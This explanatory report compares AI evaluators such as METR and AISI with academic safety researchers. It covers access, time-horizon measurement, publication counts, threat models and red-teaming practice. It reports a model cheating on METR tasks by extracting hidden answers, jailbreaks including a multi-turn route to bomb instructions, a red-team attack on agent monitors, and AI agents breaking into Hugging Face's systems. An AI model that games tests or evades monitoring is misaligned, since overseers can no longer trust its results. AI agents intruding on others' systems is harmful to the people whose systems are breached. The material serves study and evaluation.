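# How AI evaluation teams and academic AI safety researchers work together, and why they often do not

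## Who tests advanced AI models, and how does their work differ from academic research?

AI evaluation is the structured testing of AI models to find out what they can do, what they tend to do and what people can make them do. The models discussed here come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for unintended behaviour. Companies and governments use the results to help judge whether a model is safe enough to release and what safeguards it needs.

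Four groups test advanced AI models. Developers have their own evaluators and red teams. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer, many of them small non-profits or specialist firms. Government institutes test on behalf of a state. Academic researchers work mainly for universities, where careers depend on publication and peer review. Academics usually want findings that hold for more than one model, while the other testers mostly have to assess a particular model, often by a deadline someone else has set.

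### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. For example, outside testers ran SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In red teaming, which is less structured, people look for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, though specialists disagree about how much more the term should cover. In April 2026, red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safeguards) in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

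Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before public release, typically using a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model during development. OpenAI gave several outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5 so that they could test its hacking skills, among other things. A system card is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

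How much a tester can learn also depends on access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions and reads the answers, as any customer could. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. For example, a tester might see the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next word, and so notice that it almost answered a question it refused. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture, the training data and the development records. A tester with the weights can retrain the model on harmful material to find out what someone who stole them could do.

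Real arrangements do not fit neatly into these levels. In June 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR had more access than a customer, but only through OpenAI's interface.

### From war games to government institutes

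*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. In the 1990s, organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to attack their own systems in much the same way. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

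Outside testing of frontier models began at about the same time. OpenAI dates its practice of giving independent evaluators early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, and METR's list of model evaluations opens that same month with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. (METR was then a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.)

Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park and set up its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The United States created a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which made voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government narrowed CAISI's mandate towards national security.

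### Who employs the testers, and who reads the results

**Developers' own teams** work for the company whose product they test. They report first to the colleagues who decide on release, so they work to the release schedule. The public gets a system card, which has tables, confidence intervals and stated limitations like a scientific paper, but isn't published in a journal and can change after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. One amendment corrected the scores on a health benchmark because the company had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this in the change log, since an outsider could hardly have caught the error from the card alone.

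Some outsiders have therefore studied the cards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how far readers could verify what the companies reported. The centre did not test the models.

**Third-party evaluators** tend to specialise. Hurel and colleagues name METR, which measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend; Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity; and AVERI, which works on auditing. None of the four is a university, so wider access for organisations like these can leave academics' access unchanged.

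Their finances differ too. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result, while METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does take free access and usage credits. Evaluators write for the developer's safety staff and, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, for everyone else. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen) whose weights anyone can download and test without the developer's permission.

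Developers in turn cite this work. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that METR's findings were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

Government institutes answer to ministers and security officials, and they also report back to the developer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three planned tiers of testing. The lightest consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers a second tier with manual work, and a serious one triggers full expert red teaming that can last several weeks. Because release dates leave so little time, staff write and review the methods, and even a draft of the report, before they test the model.

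The institute publishes some results and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It handles findings related to national security more cautiously. It has said that the science is too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. It also cannot require companies to let it test their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

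**Academic researchers** write for reviewers and other researchers. They usually study models that are already on sale, and companies don't wait for their results before a release. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference, is fairly typical. It defines twelve measures of reliability, applies them to 15 models released over 24 months, and finds that reliability improved far less than accuracy. It gives a formula for every measure, so another team can repeat the work or dispute it.

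### One question, two studies

METR is best known for asking how long a software task an AI model can complete on its own. Length is measured by the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes. Evaluators and academics would both consider this a good question, but they would try to answer it in quite different ways.

Evaluators do most of their work before they receive a model. METR writes self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic scorer. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

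Testing a new model can be quick once the tasks have been built. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff connect the model to a scaffold (software that gives it tools and manages its steps) and tune the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each real task. These roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but things break and people have to read through suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with only days would have to cut the tuning or the reading, which would make the results less reliable. AISI warns that its lightest tier of testing gives low confidence that testers have seen the best a model can do.

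The analysis is simple enough to fix in advance. Let *p* be the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human *t* minutes. METR's original method fits, for each model,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

where α reflects how capable the model is and β how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β, and the "50% time horizon" is 2 to the power α/β. With made-up values of α = 6 and β = 1, that is 64 minutes. If one asks for 80% success instead, the left side becomes 1.39 and the horizon drops to about 24 minutes.

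An estimate of this kind can be rough and still be useful. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, but METR could still conclude that the model was a low-risk step along the existing trend, which was what it wanted to find out.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that scaffold. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an upper bound of 11,400, if it excluded those runs. METR called none of these numbers robust. It still had to assess the risk, and it judged that the model could not fully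 automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A university group with the same data could have waited for better tasks before drawing a conclusion.

An academic with a year and access only to public models would probably begin by testing many of them under the same conditions. The Princeton group's methods, which it applied to other benchmarks, would carry over well. The academic could run each task repeatedly, reword the instructions, make a tool fail on purpose, and see what changes. One of the group's measures takes the success rate *p* on each task and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, and a model that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have the same average success rate, but anyone relying on them would want to know the difference.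 GPT-5 falls somewhere between the two. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Universities may not have the budget to pay engineers to do timed tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates human completion times from which tasks AI models solve and which they fail.

A year is also long enough to check the assumptions behind a measurement. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) ran no new tests for *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to question the assumption, built into the equation above, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, and estimated its shape from the data. To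 check the result, they repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden outcomes. Their estimates did better than a straight-line fit on all twelve scores they used.

The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's famous chart. This bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

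Nguyen and Fithian's analysis matters less for the newest models, because the estimates that shift most belong to AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. They also do not dispute the exponential growth. Their data stop in May 2026 and their paper came out in October, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, so no release decision could have waited for it. The paper should help with the next set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect that longer tasks will keep to the straight line, and METR badly needs longer tasks because it already treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

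### People who belong to more than one group

Many of the people who do these two kinds of work do not fit neatly into "practitioner" or "academic". *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a workshop for both groups, has twelve authors from six universities, OpenAI and Microsoft. One of them, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, founded Microsoft's AI red team and held a fellowship at Berkeley. Mary Gray held both a senior post at Microsoft Research and a faculty position at Indiana University. Emily Tseng had moved from a doctorate at Cornell to a postdoctoral job at Microsoft.

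Methods also pass between the two groups. AISI writes everything down in advance and calls this "preregistration", a term from academic science, where the practice stops researchers from adjusting their methods to suit their results. AISI adopted it largely because it was short of time. The straight-line fit that Nguyen and Fithian set out to beat came from a METR research note.

The purpose of the work is a better test. A practitioner here is someone who evaluates a model to inform a decision about that particular system, whoever employs them. METR's staff were practitioners in June 2026, when they had to reach a view on GPT-5.6 Sol. Three months earlier, they had published a study that a statistics department could have produced. METR (2026) examined its own statistical assumptions and reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

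## Do practitioners and academics study the same problems?

The same person can be a practitioner one month and a researcher the next, so nobody can simply count what each group studies. Several teams have instead counted what companies and universities publish. These counts compare employers rather than kinds of work, and they miss whatever evaluators put in system cards or keep private, but they still give a reasonable picture of which problems get attention.

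### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

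The sorting was mostly automatic. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness" roughly halved the collection, and a language model from OpenAI then removed irrelevant papers. A model also put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, including alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment. Each paper could have only one category, which affects the results. For example, several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, went under alignment or another category rather than risks after deployment, although sycophancy is also a risk to people who use the finished product.

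The team divided the credit for the many papers with authors from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities published 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' published work on generative AI (about a sixth) than of the universities' (12%).

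Other researchers cite company papers much more than university papers. Across all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, the companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858, even though the universities had written more than twice as many papers. Google accounts for 69,453 of the corporate citations, and the other four companies' combined total is well below the universities'. The corporate lead is broader in safety research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities.

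The two groups' research subjects also diverged. Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models not yet released to the public, while research on ethics and bias became almost entirely academic. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to a belief that the main danger comes from the model itself rather than its use.

They then searched all the papers for words connected with eight areas where AI products could do serious harm. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The table gives the number of papers in each area, after dividing authorship. The figures in brackets are shares of each group's generative AI papers, calculated from the counts in Strauss and colleagues.

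| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
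| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The gap between companies and universities varies by topic, so Strauss and colleagues' description of severe neglect by the companies is only partly right. Companies do lag on medicine and misinformation, but they publish on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which makes sense for firms whose customers complain when a product gives false information. The two groups hardly differ on influence over behaviour, and neither had any papers on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them. When the team used language models to sort the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with products in use, and the share was also similar for both groups.

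The percentages also look misleadingly small because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A rough calculation from the paper's own breakdown suggests that around two in five of the matching papers count as safety research, and that these make up about a sixth of all the safety papers. The word lists are narrow too. The medical list has "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients.

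### How far to trust the count

The study's six prominent American universities cannot represent academia as a whole. Its omissions on the practitioners' side are worse, because it leaves out system cards and does not look at third-party evaluators or government institutes. METR and AISI therefore do not appear as institutions, though readers might easily take the study as a comparison of evaluators with academics.

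Citations are an imperfect measure of influence because they count use by other researchers but don't measure whether a result changed a release decision. The totals also leave out OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, and nobody collected papers from Meta's website. Both gaps make the companies look less influential than they were.

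*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Only nine papers, or 11%, were about safety evaluations. The companies were evaluating their models throughout this period, so the low count suggests that most of that work went into system cards or was not published.

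Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might not publish its research. A safety technique may also make models more capable, so a paper could help competitors. It could also help foreign governments or teach attackers how to get around a safeguard. Sometimes staff just don't want the trouble of writing a paper. To allow for unpublished research, the team also asked how each kind of research could benefit a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and products. Companies have good reason to study training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, because it also makes chatbots more helpful.

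They identified three subjects that companies had barely published on and had little reason to take up. Safety in systems of many interacting AIs had no papers. "Model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem, had one. Safety by design, for example through formal proofs, had two. The prediction about interacting AIs held up for a while, since Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, still found research on the safety of AI agents notably absent from the companies' output.

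### Have things changed since March 2025?

There is much more safety research now than in 2020. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). More than half of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025, so a count that ends in March 2025 misses a large part of the field.

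Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and that only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The difference in mentions of harm is partly a result of their definitions. They put each paper in a single class, defining ethics as research on the harms AI does to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper about discrimination would therefore go under ethics almost automatically. The 94% figure doesn't have this problem. The papers come from peer-reviewed conferences to which universities contribute heavily, so companies can't be the only ones that prefer to test models in isolation. Silva and Oduro did not separate papers by employer, so their study cannot show whether the gap that Strauss and colleagues measured has grown or shrunk.

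*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines who works with whom across about 127,000 papers posted to the AI section of a large preprint server between 2021 and 2025. Universities still supply the most papers. Papers with both academic and company authors remain well below the number expected if authors from the two sectors mixed at random. Random mixing is a demanding standard, since people tend to write with nearby colleagues, and the data cover all of AI. Still, Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between their two groups.

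Red teaming may be an exception. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, searched two popular sites for datasets of prompts designed to make language models misbehave. Of the 107 they identified, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities and companies together, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. Nearly a third were joint work, which suggests that universities and companies are not working entirely separately in this area. These counts don't show whether the people involved have realistic attackers in mind.

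### Realistic and unrealistic attackers

Computer-security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Practitioners were complaining about academic threat models well before ChatGPT, mostly those for classifiers such as spam filters and image recognisers.

A typical academic attack on a classifier uses gradients. The researcher calculates how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the model's error, then alters the input in the direction that increases the error most. A small change chosen this way can make a phishing detector accept a fake login page. The researcher needs access to the model's internals to calculate the gradients, or many queries to estimate them.

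*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by people from both industry and academia, argued that criminals rarely use gradient-based attacks. The idea came out of a seminar in Germany in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". According to the paper, security staff have not made defences against sophisticated tactics a priority because attackers use simple ones.

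They supported this with three case studies. In one, a security company gave them data from a working phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The team reviewed a sample, and their project website has screenshots of 100 of the pages. The great majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, the team found tricks that had been around for decades.

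Facebook's spam filter is another example. It has several layers, each combining machine learning with ordinary rules. The early layers block anyone who acts at scale, including attackers who send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning works best in the bottom layer, which few events reach. Attackers also see the result only after a delay and can't tell which layer produced it. Fooling the neural network is therefore only a small part of getting past the filter.

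The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams had relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wants to save time as well as queries might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

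Apruzzese and colleagues then checked whether research papers reported this kind of cost. Of 1,549 papers at four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it has gaps. The phishing pages came from a set that the detector was unsure about. A very good gradient attack would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never have entered that set. The team also found no gradient attacks in a public database of AI incidents, but such a database can only list attacks that somebody noticed. At the end of their presentation, the team acknowledged that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Later papers sometimes repeat the claim without adding evidence, as *A No-Defense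 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) does for systems that detect network intrusions.

### What companies let outsiders do

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) studied the question from the defenders' side, using an anonymous survey of people who worked with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, 271 people responded, 201 of them completely. The team recruited them through social media, personal contacts and online communities, did not pay them, and did not require any knowledge of security. About three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America, a third were at firms with fewer than 50 employees, and half had models in production. Most of the questions were about who could see or change their data and models.

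The team compared the answers with the assumptions academic papers make about six common types of attack. All six were possible against at least some respondents' systems, but researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they usually do. For instance, "white-box" evasion requires an attacker to know the model's internals and choose its inputs, but only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders that much access. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that require only sending inputs and seeing outputs.

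Research on poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data, had a similar problem. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Most respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data. Attackers might still plant something on a public website that a company later collects data from, but companies tended to take either a lot of their data from public sources or none.

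The table shows the clearest comparison, which is between the query limits that respondents reported to Grosse and colleagues and the number of queries that published attacks need. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries an outsider can make | Respondents | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
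| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Most published attacks fall in the middle of the table, while most companies are near the top or at the very bottom. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on any system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed over 1,000. The research therefore applied to real systems, though only a minority of them. The survey also asked only what access companies give people, and attackers can gain access without permission.

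Academics do study some of the problems practitioners face. Nearly half the respondents further trained somebody else's model on their own data, which lets in any backdoor the original model contains. Twelve of 32 papers on backdoors studied exactly that situation.

### Does the mismatch persist for language models?

Neither study can settle this. The phishing and spam cases concern classifiers, and Grosse and colleagues did not survey people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT.

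The complaint about access is weaker than it used to be. Companies that sell chatbots want millions of strangers to query them, so the "unlimited" row of the table now describes ordinary commercial products. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and compute as many gradients as they like. Academics who assume this much access are therefore describing many real systems accurately.

Majumdar and colleagues repeated the complaint about sophistication in 2025, writing that real attacks on AI are often simpler than those in academic papers, though they were citing earlier work. The claim is difficult to check from published research because companies have little reason to describe their defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that a successful attack makes a publishable paper, while the company's fix may stay secret. Readers could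 conclude that a problem has no solution when several companies have already dealt with it.

The best recent evidence comes from two sets of interviews with people who do red teaming. Both need some care over who was talking.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-team datasets and called them all "practitioners". Fifteen were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people the team invited from industry agreed to take part. Most of the interviewees are academic researchers in the sense used here, so the study is good evidence mainly about how academics do red teaming.

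Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the goal is to find as many different prompts as possible that make the model misbehave. They judged their methods by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the enormous space of possible prompts they covered. One considered cost, but only the researcher's bill for queries, not the kind of cost that Apruzzese and colleagues wanted people to consider.

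This approach leaves out a lot. Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts, but one of the other three had found that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then give them after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Those who reused old datasets usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too. One complained that many of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, are the same action in different words. Another said that jailbreaks are not always as harmful as they seem, since a model may respond to a dangerous question with made-up instructions that would never work. Judging whether instructions would work takes a specialist, such as a chemist for a question about poison gas, but none of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

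One interviewee, a research scientist, instead began by asking what the application was for, since a chatbot for an insurance company would need different test data from another product. This is much closer to how a practitioner has to think.

The other study, *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), includes more practitioners. Its 17 interviewees in China included staff at technology companies, contractors at outside testing firms and five university researchers. One university researcher used optimisation algorithms to generate attack prompts, drawing on the model's internals when they were available and on other mathematical techniques when they were not. By contrast, a contractor who wanted to flood a system with misinformation collected false stories from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each of them many times. This is much the same contrast that Apruzzese and colleagues described,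 now in work on language models, but the evidence is a few people's accounts of their own work.

In companies, someone other than the evaluators had often decided what to look for. One interviewee worked on a system that writes comments under social media posts. The team of four divided up a list of keywords, and each person watched for their share. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the model to produce them. The academics chose which risks to study, usually based on the literature or their own expertise.

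Timing was a bigger problem. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming started only after the product had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when serious findings are expensive to act on. A contractor testing weather-prediction software got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The client's leaders were furious, ordered the attacks to stop and wanted the defending team to win. An engineer at an online shopping company said its policy on safety rules was to be the "second least" compliant firm, so that regulators would go after someone else.

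The weather attack would probably have made a good paper for an academic, but to the contractor it was a threat to the project. So when the two groups appear to study different problems, part of the reason may be that their employers differ in which findings they are willing to hear. The published record can't show this.

Ren and colleagues studied a small, fairly junior group. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. Chinese content rules also explain some of the keyword lists. The results may not carry over to the red teams at Anthropic or OpenAI, which have more money and different regulators. For language models in general, academics still seem to favour more elaborate attacks than practitioners, who prefer simpler or more tightly specified ones, but nobody has measured the difference with a survey comparable to that of Grosse and colleagues.

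Hardly anyone in either study had asked users what might harm them. The dataset builders tended to test for a generic population, and the red-teamers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect.

### Could this be a sensible division of labour?

It can be useful for practitioners and academics to study different problems. If companies are already spending heavily on a problem, a university that works on it with less money may add little. Delaney and colleagues advise funders to find out what companies are likely to do, avoid duplicating it and make different "bets", so that safety does not depend on one approach being right.

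The same reasoning can justify studying unrealistic attackers. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of the model should also withstand one with less. Attackers also improve, and research takes time, so academics who waited until criminals were computing gradients would start too late. Company red teams with a release date can't easily spend a year on an attack nobody has tried. Even Apruzzese and colleagues said that the papers they criticised had significant findings.

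Some of the publication figures fit this view. Companies train the models, so training methods are a natural subject for them. Universities write most of the papers on medicine and misinformation and nearly all of those on bias, where a company might not want to publicize its findings. There is no reason to expect the two columns of the earlier table to match.

The division of labour between companies and universities leaves gaps, because neither pays much attention to persuasion, emotional dependence or conversations that go wrong over many turns. Both have come to focus on a model answering prompts in a laboratory, which is convenient to study. A funder looking for a neglected topic could start with what happens to people after months of using a model.

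It also matters whether each group can do its share of the work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that academics are well placed to study interpretability, because it does not require the largest models and leads naturally to papers. They may be right, but interpretability was already the companies' second-largest subject, so it is not much of a gap. The harms of products in everyday use are a gap, and universities are free to publish bad news about them, while the companies have the records of conversations between users and models.

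## How much can outside researchers see, and what may they publish?

A university researcher can test a public chatbot and publish whatever they find. An evaluator working inside the company sees far more, but the company usually checks the report before anyone else reads it. People call both "access", so it is clearer to ask separately how deeply outsiders can inspect a model, when they can inspect it, and what they may publish.

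The black-box, grey-box and white-box levels mostly describe access to the model, but evaluators may also want incident reports, monitoring logs and frank conversations with engineers. They might get access during training, while the company's own staff are using the model, shortly before release or only afterwards. Publication rights range from complete freedom to a company veto.

An arrangement can give outside researchers broad access but restrict what they may publish. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR had read the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it did neither, and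 METR kept all its conclusions.

### Informal arrangements, 2023 to early 2026

Outside evaluators became well known before they had much access. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 in early 2023, it used an earlier version than the one OpenAI launched and did not fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples). Nobody could reliably judge what the launched model might do without testing that version and fine-tuning it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but it had no formal arrangement for testing future models.

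Other outside researchers had less access. A May 2024 post was titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Someone from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, replied that the organisation wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but that each company could decide whether to allow this unless the US government required it.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. These agreements were voluntary, as was OpenAI's agreement with the British institute, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

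By 2025, private evaluators were getting models earlier too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers and said assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. In another answer in the survey, the respondent declined to name the outside organisations involved.

All this testing happened just before release, which METR thought was too late. In January 2025, it argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. It wanted companies to disclose how they would decide whether to train larger models and how they would handle the risks of internal use. It also called for much stronger whistleblower protections.

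METR then gained more access to the companies' internal systems and documents. In March 2026, METR's *Updates* reported the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A similar exercise at OpenAI followed in October. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that the company had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

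The terms varied between projects. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control over that version. METR had less freedom to publish its review of Anthropic's August report, where Anthropic kept a veto.

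### The dispute over publication

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters story in The Indian Express.

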